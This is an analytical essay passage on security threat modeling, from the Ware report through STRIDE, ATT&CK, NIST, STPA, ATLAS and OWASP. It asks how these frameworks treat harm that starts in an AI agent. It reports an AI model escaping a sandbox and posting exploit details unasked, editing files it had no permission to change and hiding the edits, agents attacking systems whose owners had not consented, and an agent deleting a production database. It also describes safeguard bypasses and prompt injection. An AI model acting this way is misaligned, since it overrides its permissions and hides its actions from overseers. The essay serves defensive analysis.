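Carlini and colleagues defend this approach with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a critical part of defense. The researchers expect language models to eventually follow the same course, after a dangerous period. Glasswing is a longer and more selective version of the head start that Farmer and Venema gave their expert sites.

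The German court's question about the developer's intention doesn't help much with Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't train the model specifically to hack, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On the court's reading, it would probably fall outside section 202c however dangerous it was. Under Anthropic's own safeguards, whether a request was answered could depend on who sent it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes automated monitoring for prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and for dual uses, such as developing exploits. Anthropic chose not to block these requests from Glasswing partners, so that trusted defenders could do their work. For general-release models with similar skills, it planned to block the prohibited requests and many of the riskier dual-use ones.

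*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations to the project. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A restriction by one company can therefore give defenders only a little extra time.

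Restricting access by user also requires knowing who the users are. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

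The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated a complaint researchers had made in 2015, that defenders use this capability every day. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, though it also named other companies' models that could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

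All of this concerns misuse. Vetting users is a sensible response to it, but does much less about actions that a model chooses itself. The system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The test was authorized and had a legitimate purpose, and the company that owned the secured computer had agreed to the escape, so checking the request's purpose and authorization would have revealed no problem.

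In another case, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept its edits out of the change history. Anthropic says that this kind of concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions in internal testing, and that it saw no clear case in the final version. The company is reporting on its own product, although it had little to gain by inventing the incidents. At a rate of one in 100,000 interactions, a model with millions of users would still produce many incidents.

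Limiting access reduces this risk somewhat. With fewer users, a model has fewer occasions to go wrong, and an organization that has met Anthropic's security requirements may contain the damage better. But Anthropic notes that people have reason to give more capable models more freedom and less supervision. Experts who trust the model could be especially prone to do so.

A client who orders a penetration test can also consent only to attacks on its own systems. A tester using Metasploit picks the target, but an agent may pick one itself, and later in 2026 models under test broke into the systems of companies that had not consented. The German court's distinction between expecting a crime and accepting it might help a judge decide how much to blame the tester, but it wouldn't help the tester predict which systems the agent will attack.

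Besides vetting users, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether an early version of Mythos Preview was likely to damage the company's internal systems before letting its own staff use the model widely. The staff already had permission to use those systems, so checking who they were would not have shown whether the model was likely to cause damage.

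## How threat modeling came to center on attackers, 1970 to 2018

Security practitioners learned to ask about people both from the disputes over hacking tools and from their methods for working out what can go wrong in a system. Those methods began with military computers and at first covered accidents as well as attacks.

### The Ware and Anderson reports

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. The US military wanted the savings, but a shared machine could hold secret files while serving people who had no clearance to read them. Ware (1967) wrote in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* that such machines were vulnerable to the "accidental or deliberate divulgence of information". Later that year, Willis Ware, who worked at the RAND Corporation, became chairman of a Defense Department task force on the problem.

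The task force's findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), which people in the field call the Ware report. It sorts vulnerabilities into three categories:

- accidental disclosure: a failure of hardware or software, or a mistake by staff with no bad intent, that exposes information or breaches some part of the system
- deliberate penetration: a covert attempt to take information, to make the system work for the intruder or to make it unreliable for its owner
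- physical attack: an open assault on the premises, for example by a mob, which the task force left out of its scope

Ware's group wanted designers to counteract "both accidental and deliberate events". It noted that operating systems had grown too large for anyone to test every set of conditions, so a rare combination of user actions could trigger unanticipated behavior. It also warned that a clever attacker might learn to cause such malfunctions on purpose and disguise them as genuine faults. The incident in which the retailer's own agent deleted its database would fit fairly well under accidental disclosure because, despite its name, that category includes software failures that breach the system without exposing anything. To classify the incident that way, an assessor would only have to agree that the agent's shortcut was a failure.

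Two years later the emphasis had shifted to the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force that this was the main unsolved problem. James Anderson and two other members of his panel had also served under Ware, so new people don't explain the change. The panel agreed that accidental spills of classified information were serious, but it thought engineers could deal with most such problems by "well understood techniques", whereas no commercial system could withstand a malicious user. The designers of those systems had assumed a "benign environment", and their controls existed "to contain accidents or errors".

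Schafer's memoir, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, gives an example of that assumption. Schafer and some colleagues wrote a program called CANCER that took over the operating system to make room for their own work. It sometimes crashed the machine and angered other users, but people dismissed it as "college kids having fun". Anderson's panel was therefore correcting a real bias toward accidents.

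The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamperproof, run every time, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The Honeywell system that Anderson examined failed these requirements. Most of its supervisor program ran with the memory checks off, and the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

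A reference monitor checks whether a program may use a file, regardless of the reason. That makes it a cause-blind control, meaning a safeguard that limits harm whatever the cause. If the retailer's agent had no permission to delete the production database, a monitor would block the shortcut as reliably as it would block a thief. In the example, though, the agent did have permission, so the monitor would allow the command. Anderson also listed hardware faults among the things his principles left out, because experience with large shared systems suggested that such faults seldom affected security.

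### STRIDE

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, April 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams STRIDE, a checklist for finding threats while a product was still in design. Each letter stands for a category of threat. For some categories, but not all, the paper's examples include threats without an attacker.

| Category | Meaning | Example with an attacker | Example without one |
|---|---|---|---|
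| Spoofing | Posing as another user or system | A web page imitates the logon screen and collects passwords | None |
| Tampering | Changing data improperly | An intruder alters data crossing a network | Faulty code corrupts data |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action because no record proves it | Nobody logs the failed attempts to break into an account | A user deletes a sensitive file by accident and leaves no trace |
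| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic | A new file reuses disk space that still holds another file's data |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Malformed network traffic crashes a server | A program divides by zero and crashes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than one should have | Specially crafted input makes the system run an intruder's code | None |

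Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. They reserved "attack" for the act of a "malicious intruder". Their definition of a threat therefore included accidents, but later accounts of the method were narrower. In *Threat Modeling*, an article for Microsoft's developer magazine, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues tell readers to consider "how an intruder might go about attacking" a system. Shostack writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper was not publicly available for more than a decade, so most people outside Microsoft probably learned STRIDE from accounts like this one. A 2025 course text, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology*, still teaches the six STRIDE categories.

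A team that had already thought of the retailer's shortcut could easily classify it. The deletion is tampering because it changes data, and denial of service because the shop can't take orders. The overlap wouldn't matter much. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism" and says each category is useful because it comes with a set of possible remedies.

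Thinking of the shortcut is harder. Someone going through the letters asks who might tamper with the database, and naturally thinks of an outsider or a disgruntled employee. Kohnfelder and Garg came closer to it in a list of further problems that software alone could not solve. They used "trust abuse" for software from a trusted supplier that violates a user's privacy, "intentionally or unintentionally", for example by sending the user's profile back to the supplier. In that case the problem comes from the product itself, although a programmer wrote the code responsible.

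### Attack trees

The same year, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized a method that starts from a single attacker goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts that goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down further. Some branches are alternatives (OR), and others are steps the attacker must all complete (AND). An analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom and works upward. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose that one, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

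Schneier's example is a safe. Part of the tree might look like this, with his figures for bribery and threats and invented ones for eavesdropping:

- Get the combination from the owner (OR): $20,000
  - Bribe the owner: $20,000
  - Threaten the owner: $60,000
  - Eavesdrop on the owner (AND): $70,000
    - Listen in on a conversation: $30,000
    - Get the owner to say the combination during it: $40,000

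The cheapest branch is bribery, so the top node costs min(20,000, 60,000, 70,000) = $20,000. If the owner's employer pays him more and a successful bribe then costs $80,000, the attacker switches to threats. The top node rises only to $60,000, so part of the raise adds no security.

Engineers had long used a similar diagram, the fault tree, to study accidents. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines fault tree analysis as starting from an undesired event and finding "all realistic ways" it can occur. A fault tree for the loss of the retailer's database could include the agent's shortcut beside a disk failure and a burglary. The arithmetic would have to change, because an attack tree's result is only the cheapest branch, whereas nobody chooses among accidents and each additional branch adds to the danger. If n independent causes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at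 least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With three causes at 1 percent each, that is about 3 percent.

An agent fits neither calculation well. Like an attacker, it can search for a route to a goal and try another when one fails. But its goal is to install the update, and the lost database is a side effect. A tree with "delete the database" at the top leads an analyst to look for somebody who wants it deleted. Schneier makes that more likely by telling analysts to combine the tree with what they know about their attackers. For example, organized criminals can pay for expensive attacks, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to blackmail. An analyst could instead build a different tree, with the agent's assigned task at the top and the harmful ways of completing it below.

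### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, built its ATT&CK catalogue from records of what intruders had done. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on part of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them. MITRE created the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques. By April 2018, the version for business networks had 219.

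ATT&CK is a large table. Each column is a tactic, a goal the adversary has at that stage, such as staying in the network after a restart. The cells below it are techniques for achieving that goal, such as scheduling a task that relaunches the intruder's program. Separate entries link techniques to known groups and their software. For example, the entry for APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence, lists its use of Mimikatz, a program that copies passwords from a computer's memory.

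Of the methods in this section, ATT&CK is the least able to describe harm without an attacker, and its makers never meant it to. Strom and colleagues state that it takes the adversary's perspective. They prefer techniques from reported intrusions to theoretical ones, although they also accept published research by teams that test defenses. This keeps the catalogue realistic but leaves no obvious way to add a kind of harm that no adversary has caused or demonstrated. MITRE later applied the same design to attacks on AI systems in a companion catalogue, ATLAS.

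Defenders could still use it to catch some failures that originate in a model. An alarm for password copying should go off when an AI agent copies passwords, because the alarm responds to the behavior, but the analyst who answers it will probably start looking for an intruder.

### Standards that kept accidents and floods

While these methods concentrated on attackers, the general standards continued to list other sources of harm. *Threat Consequences* (Shirey, 2000), part of a glossary for internet engineers, sorts threats by result into disclosure, deception, disruption and usurpation, and marks accidental causes with an asterisk. The revised glossary, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007; RFC 4949), defines a threat as a potential for a violation of security, which exists when some entity, circumstance or event could cause harm. It divides threats into intentional ones,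 which come from an intelligent entity such as a criminal organization, and accidental ones, which are human errors, equipment malfunctions and natural disasters. Its definition of security, which the archives project InterPARES Trust reproduces, includes freedom from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction, or loss". The agent's deletion clearly meets the general definitions, but it is much less clear whether it would be an intentional or an accidental threat.

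ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard for managing information security risks, likewise covers threats of natural and human origin, whether accidental or deliberate. An annex to its 2011 edition labels example threats D for deliberate, A for accidental and E for environmental. Fire has all three labels, and theft of equipment has only D. The labels work well for fire because the same sprinklers work whether the cause was arson or a faulty heater.

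NIST's guide lists four types of threat source and gives more detail than the other standards on how to rate a source once an assessor has found it.

| Type | NIST's wording | What assessors rate | Fit with the agent's shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Those who "seek to exploit the organization's dependence on cyber resources" | Capability, intent and targeting | The agent is capable but has no hostile aim |
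| Accidental | "Erroneous actions taken by individuals" in their everyday work | Range of effects | It resembles an employee's bad decision, but no individual made it |
| Structural | Equipment or software failures from "aging, resource depletion", or conditions outside the expected range | Range of effects | The source is software, but nothing wore out or ran short |
| Environmental | "Natural disasters and failures of critical infrastructures" that the organization can't control | Range of effects | An outside company may supply the model, as it might supply electricity, but the supply didn't fail |

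Assessors score each characteristic on five levels from very low to very high. *Capability* covers an adversary's expertise, resources and opportunities. *Targeting* runs from an adversary who may have no particular organization in mind to one who studies a single organization persistently. *Intent* runs from vandalism to the destruction of a core business function. Even at the lowest level of intent, the adversary "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organization's systems, so the scale has no score for an agent whose only goal is to install an update.

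For the other three types, assessors rate only the range of effects, meaning how much of the organization's computing the event would reach. That is sensible for a flood, which doesn't search for a way around a barrier. An AI agent might, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did when it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change. The guide calls this kind of adaptation "threat shifting", defined as changing the timing, target, resources or method of an attack in response to safeguards, but attributes it only to adversaries.

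Assessors can therefore choose only between sources with both skill and hostile intent and sources with neither. An AI agent has skill without hostile intent, so an assessor has to either invent a motive and rate it as an adversary, or rate it like a flood and ignore its ability to get around a safeguard. A careful assessor could adapt the scales to rate an agent on its capability, permissions and range of effects. The guide dates from 2012, so its printed scales understandably don't suggest this.

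### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method that puts less weight on finding the source. Her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), described in a 2004 article and later in the book *Engineering a Safer World*, attributes losses to inadequate control of how a system behaves, even when every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the craft's software had probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. There was no attacker, and the sensors and software worked as specified.

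An analyst applies STAMP through a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). For the retailer it might go as follows:

1. Name the losses that matter, such as losing the customers' orders.
2. Draw who or what controls what. The engineer gives the agent tasks, the agent sends commands to the database, and results come back to both.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Deleting the production database is dangerous when no recent backup exists.
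4. Look for ways in which the dangerous case could come about, and add constraints. One might be that the database refuses any deletion that a person has not confirmed.

The shortcut appears at the third step, before anyone has asked about motives. At the fourth step, an insider, a hidden instruction, a wrong address and the agent's own choice would all appear as ways to reach the same dangerous command.

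William Young and Leveson extended the procedure to security as STPA-Sec. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), they argued that security specialists focused too much on tactics against particular threats and should start from the losses an organization can't accept. Analysts then consider both deliberate and accidental causes of those losses. This approach suits AI agents better than attacker-centered methods do because analysts don't have to classify the agent's motive.

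Drawing an STPA-Sec control structure for a large company takes a lot of work, though, and the result doesn't show how likely each cause is. In the fourth step, analysts also have to identify what a controller assumes about the system it controls. An engineer can find those assumptions in an autopilot's code, but not in a language model's weights. The constraint on deletions would still work, but engineers would have to test the agent to find out when the constraint is likely to be needed. STPA-Sec is also less helpful than ATT&CK for recognizing an intruder who is already in the network, which is what ATT&CK is designed to do.

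### Why practitioners favored attackers

In Anderson's time, attackers were the neglected problem. Organizations had always made some provision for errors and accidents, but even in the mid-1980s many businesses had only recently realized that people might harm their computers on purpose. Reliability engineers and disaster planners already dealt with floods and failing disks, so security specialists took on attackers.

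Attackers also deserve continuing attention because, unlike accidents, they respond to defenses, so a fix that worked last year may not work now. By the time Kohnfelder and Garg wrote, there was a commercial reason too. They told Microsoft's teams that customers' computers had become very attractive targets and that successful attacks could cost millions of dollars.

A technical argument also supports planning against an opponent, even if attackers aren't the most common cause of harm. Suppose a designer lists the actions an opponent could take and ensures that none of them causes a loss above some limit. An accident that consists of one of those actions can't exceed that limit either, however likely it is. Designing against an attacker therefore also limits the damage from many accidents. The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham made a similar suggestion in *Programming Satan's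 Computer* (1995). They compared designing security protocols to programming a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, and hoped the lessons would help with ordinary machines that go wrong by accident.

The coding errors that Kohnfelder and Garg list can crash a program by accident, and an intruder can exploit some of them. Fixing those errors helps prevent both accidental crashes and intrusions, as Ware's task force would have expected.

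But the argument covers only the actions on the designer's list. If she imagines the opponent as an outsider without credentials, the list won't include a deletion by the agent's own account. It would include that deletion if she treated the agent, with all its permissions, as the opponent. To do that, she would first have to see the agent as something that can start harm, which the causal claim in tool neutrality discourages.

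The argument also doesn't apply to defenses that work by discouraging people. Schneier advises that if a safe's contents are worth $100,000, its owner need only worry about attacks that cost less. That is good advice about thieves, who can compare the cost of an attack with the value of the contents. An agent installing an update doesn't make this comparison unless someone has built it in, and the threat of prison can't deter it. Some precautions against attackers also make accidents worse. A door that stays locked when the power fails keeps burglars out, but it may trap people in a fire.

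None of the documents behind these methods justifies its focus on attackers by arguing that tools are neutral, and none shows signs of drawing on the philosophers who debated the question. Joseph Pitt's defense of neutrality was published after Anderson's report, STRIDE and attack trees. The philosophical thesis and attacker-centered threat modeling are therefore linked only by resemblance, in that both trace harm to a person.

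The resemblance is closest in ATT&CK's definitions of software. Strom and colleagues define a "tool" as available software that defenders, testers, or adversaries could use, such as Metasploit. They define "malware" as software "intended to be used for malicious purposes by adversaries". Like the German court in 2009, they accept that people make some programs for crime. They say the categories are meant to show that intruders use legitimate software as well as malware.

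## The first lists of threats to and from AI, 2018 to 2024

By 2018, security specialists had spent decades asking what an attacker would do. A younger field, AI safety, studied how AI systems could cause harm that neither designers nor users intended. People who listed the threats from AI could draw on either field, and most chose one and stated which.

### The Malicious Use report

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out the workshop's conclusions a year later. Its 26 authors included researchers from universities, think tanks, a security company and OpenAI.

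"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) starts from the premise that AI is "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is", because some tasks that need intelligence are harmless and others aren't. A program that examines software for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a drone that delivers packages may differ little from one that delivers explosives.

This comes close to the moral claim in tool neutrality, but the group also asked which properties of AI would help an attacker. A trained system can do a job faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can make copies of it. An attacker can also stay anonymous and never has to look at the victim. The report's main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a victim's friend or colleague. He has to research each victim first, which limits how many he can approach. If software does the research,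 he can approach far more people, perhaps in a language he doesn't speak. His intentions are the same, but each victim takes him less work, much as in David Morrow's account of how inventions change behavior.

Brundage and colleagues consider only cases in which a person or organization deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. They leave out mass unemployment, competitors who neglect safety in a race, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. They call these threats "real, important, and urgent" and leave unintended harm to the AI safety literature. The retailer's agent that deleted a database to get an update installed would fall outside this scope, since nobody was trying to undermine the retailer.

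The group kept the scope narrow because it thought earlier work had paid more attention to unintentional harm, such as algorithmic bias, than to deliberate harm. James Anderson's panel had made a similar correction for military computers in 1972. Tool neutrality wasn't the reason, and several of the 26 knew the AI safety literature well. Dario Amodei, for example, was lead author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents that the report cites for its account of unintended harm.

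The report also cites Amodei's paper when it lists "the exploitation of flaws in the design of autonomous systems' goals" among the weaknesses that attackers could use. That paper was about badly designed goals that cause damage without anyone exploiting them, but the list includes them only as something for an attacker to exploit. A reader who knew only the list would probably look for the attacker, although fixing the goal would prevent both kinds of harm.

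### Misuse, accident and structure

Allan Dafoe, another of the 26, soon came to think that the usual division of AI risks was too simple. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts sorted these risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Analysts who see misuse try to change a malicious person's motives or access. Those who see an accident often focus on a person too, trying to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious.

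Their best example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving a self-driving Uber. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

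A second example is Europe's railways, which some historians think contributed to the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. Others dispute this. If it is true, the railways made war more likely while working as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural and compare them to a steep slope before an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set off the avalanche.

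In the retailer's case, someone doing a structural analysis would ask why the agent had the power to delete the production database. Perhaps rival companies' agents worked without waiting for approval, and the retailer didn't want to fall behind. That explanation would be useful to a regulator, who can change the rules for all the companies at once. It is less useful to the retailer's own security analyst, who can't do much about competition in the industry and still has to decide what the agent is allowed to do tomorrow. The structural view works best as an addition to the other two, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered it.

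Their two original categories also fit negligence badly. In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He seems right about how people use the word. But "accident" can then cover both a careless company and a model that chose something nobody asked for, so a list with an accident category may still leave out the model's choice.

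### Microsoft's list of failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, November 2019) covers both attacks and unintended failures. Its two authors from Microsoft and three from Harvard wanted to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, and they tested drafts with teams at Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They define an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes to subvert the system, and an unintentional failure as one in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The retailer's deletion fits the second definition well, because the update installed but the orders were gone.

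The intentional list has eleven attacks. In seven of them the attacker breaks no access rule in the traditional technical sense:

- perturbation: altering an input to get a chosen answer, for example adding noise to a normal X-ray so that the system reports it as abnormal
- poisoning: contaminating the training data
- model inversion: recovering private features of the training data through careful queries
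- membership inference: finding out whether a given person's record was in the training data
- model stealing: copying a model by querying it
- reprogramming: getting the system to do a task its makers didn't intend
- physical adversarial examples: objects, such as special glasses, that fool an image recognition system

The examples show that some of these attacks need little access. Researchers copied a credit-scoring model in under ten minutes with 1,150 ordinary queries. In another experiment, researchers added enough false records to make up 8 percent of a medical dataset, and the model trained on it changed the dose of a blood thinner by about 75 percent for half of the patients.

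The other four attacks do break access rules, at least by the paper's classification. A malicious supplier can recover a customer's training data or build a hidden trigger into the model, and an intruder can tamper with a model that others download or exploit an ordinary bug in the software around it. Authorization had served practitioners well in disputes over hacking tools, but it helps much less against someone who sends a public service the same kind of query as every other customer.

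The second list covers six failures that can happen without an attacker. The first two involve reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want | Researchers have compiled a large collection of cases in AI |
| Side effects | The system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path |
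| Distributional shift | The system can't adapt to conditions unlike those it trained in | Two programs learned to avoid lava in a simulation, then failed when researchers moved the lava slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody has altered | Researchers find such inputs by searching for hard cases |
| Common corruption | The system can't cope with tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Fog makes an image recognition system much less accurate |
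| Incomplete testing | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions | A stop sign that has blown down in the wind |

The vase example comes from Amodei's 2016 paper. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, because it earns nothing for going around. The retailer's records were in the way of the update much as the vase was in the way of the box. The stop sign example illustrates a different point, that researchers had spent a lot of effort on attackers who subtly alter signs to fool self-driving cars, although a missing sign is more likely.

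Microsoft's 2019 list includes model-originated failure as a category, which is strong evidence that some security practitioners had considered it years before companies gave language models broad access to their databases. Microsoft meant engineers to use the list alongside a threat model. Schneier (2019), who had popularized attack trees twenty years earlier, recommended it on his blog as a good basis for threat modeling.

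Siva Kumar and colleagues classify attacks more precisely than unintended failures. For each attack, they specify whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security teams traditionally protect. They also discuss whether the attacker has broken an access rule. For all six unintended failures, they list only "Safety of the system". Yet an unintended failure that deletes a database compromises both integrity and availability. A security team that read "safety" might reasonably leave such a failure to somebody else.

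The paper reports that Microsoft changed its development process because of the list. Engineers building machine learning systems got a threat model to work through before release, and incident responders got a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. A year later, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) described the responders' rating scale as a way to triage attacks. This suggests, but does not prove, that the first half of the list affected daily work more than the second.

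### ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

The same Microsoft post announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE built with help from companies such as IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see attacks on these systems as a future problem. The matrix was for them, so its makers copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' techniques, which analysts already knew. The makers filled the matrix with adversary behavior they had checked against working commercial systems.

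The post also links to the 2019 list, but recommends it to "engineers and policymakers". The audience that most needed convincing got only the attacks. Microsoft hadn't forgotten the rest, since the 2019 list's first author, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also speaks for Microsoft in MITRE's account of the two organizations' work together.

MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) defines it as a collection of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by teams that imitate attackers. In one case, attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, causing losses of more than $77 million. In 2023 MITRE added attacks on generative AI, including one in which a malicious website took over a ChatGPT session through a plugin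 and stole the conversation history.

ATLAS has no good place for the second half of the 2019 list. Like ATT&CK, it groups every technique under an adversary's goal, but nobody wants the robot to break the vase. An editor who added "deletes a database" would have to list it under one of those goals. If an agent deleted a database unprompted, the incident wouldn't count as evidence for the entry, because it is neither an attack nor a demonstration of one. If MITRE dropped both requirements, ATLAS would become a catalogue of harmful effects. That might be useful, but defenders would learn much less from it about how intruders behave.

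It would be unfair to blame MITRE for this, since ATLAS's name makes the limit clear. The limit becomes a problem if a company uses ATLAS as its only list of AI threats. Microsoft somewhat encouraged this in the 2023 fact sheet by calling ATLAS the "de facto Rosetta Stone for security professionals" trying to make sense of AI security.

NIST made a similar choice in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It published the first edition on January 4, 2024, and an update on March 24, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats*). The update, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. It lists four main goals for attackers of generative AI: to make a system unavailable,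 to make it produce what the attacker wants, to extract private information, and to get around restrictions on harmful uses.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems also have flaws "that cause failures outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but put these out of scope. There is a good case for doing so, since they count more than 11,000 papers on attacks since 2021, and researchers in a field that large need agreed terms. But this boundary also excludes failures more serious than inaccuracy, such as the retailer's agent installing the update.

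The index of attacks lists "Misaligned Outputs" among the violations of integrity. AI safety researchers usually call a model misaligned when it pursues something its developers didn't intend, whether or not an attacker is involved. In NIST's taxonomy, an integrity violation requires an attacker who forces the system to misperform. As in the Malicious Use report, a security list has adopted a term from AI safety but limited it to cases with an attacker.

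The section on agents follows the same pattern. Vassilev and colleagues describe how hostile text could hijack an agent and make it do what an adversary specifies. This is a real danger, and the support ticket with the hidden instruction is an example. The taxonomy wasn't designed to cover an agent that does damage without being hijacked.

### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), known for ranking the main risks to web applications, provides the best counterexample to the charge that security lists omit failures that originate in the model. In 2023 it published a similar list of ten risks for software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. The eighth entry, *LLM08*, is "Excessive Agency", which OWASP defines as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected or ambiguous output,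 "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The possible causes range from prompt injection to "just a poorly-performing model".

The entry attributes the vulnerability to how developers connect the model to other systems, and it names three root causes. The first is excessive functionality, where the agent has tools it doesn't need. A developer who wants it to read documents may install an extension that can also delete them. The second is excessive permissions, where the tools have more access than the job requires, as when an extension meant only to read a database logs in with an account that can also change it. The third is excessive autonomy, where the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

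Someone who used this entry to review the retailer's agent would have had a good chance of preventing the loss. They would have asked whether the agent needed to delete anything, whether its account should reach the production database, and whether a person should approve deletions. They could have asked all of this without foreseeing the failing update or imagining an attacker. PocketOS also lost its database and backups to an agent, which, according to the company's founder, had access to the production database that it should not have had.

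The 2025 version, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, keeps the phrase "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction" but adds "manipulated" outputs to the definition and malicious or compromised peer agents to the triggers. In 2023 OWASP recommended that a person approve all actions, but in 2025 it weakened this to only high-impact ones. The change was probably realistic, since few companies would buy an agent that asked permission for every step, but it leaves developers to decide in advance which actions could do serious damage.

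Both versions have more even-handed definitions than examples. Each works through only one scenario, an attack in which an assistant that summarizes email reads a malicious message. The message makes the assistant send spam in the 2023 version and forward sensitive information in the 2025 version. The remedies would work just as well if the assistant had sent the messages on its own initiative, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the entry is about prompt injection.

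The entry is also limited to "excessive" powers, which OWASP judges by what the application needs. If the retailer wants an agent that manages databases, the power to delete one may not be excessive, and then the only remedy left is to have a person approve each deletion. OWASP also recommends ways to limit damage, such as monitoring and capping how many actions an agent can take in a given time, but these do little against a single command that destroys everything.

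Even so, not every list omitted damage without an attacker. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, which puts excessive agency third in the 2026 revision, notes that security teams use the list as a checklist for threat modeling. The excessive agency entry has given teams that use it this way a reason to consider such damage since 2023. The 2025 list also includes misinformation, which a model can produce without an attacker. But the OWASP entries don't describe how an agent that is working well might choose a damaging action. They attribute such actions to attacks, bad prompts, false output or poor performance, although an agent clever enough to find the shortcut might be performing very well.

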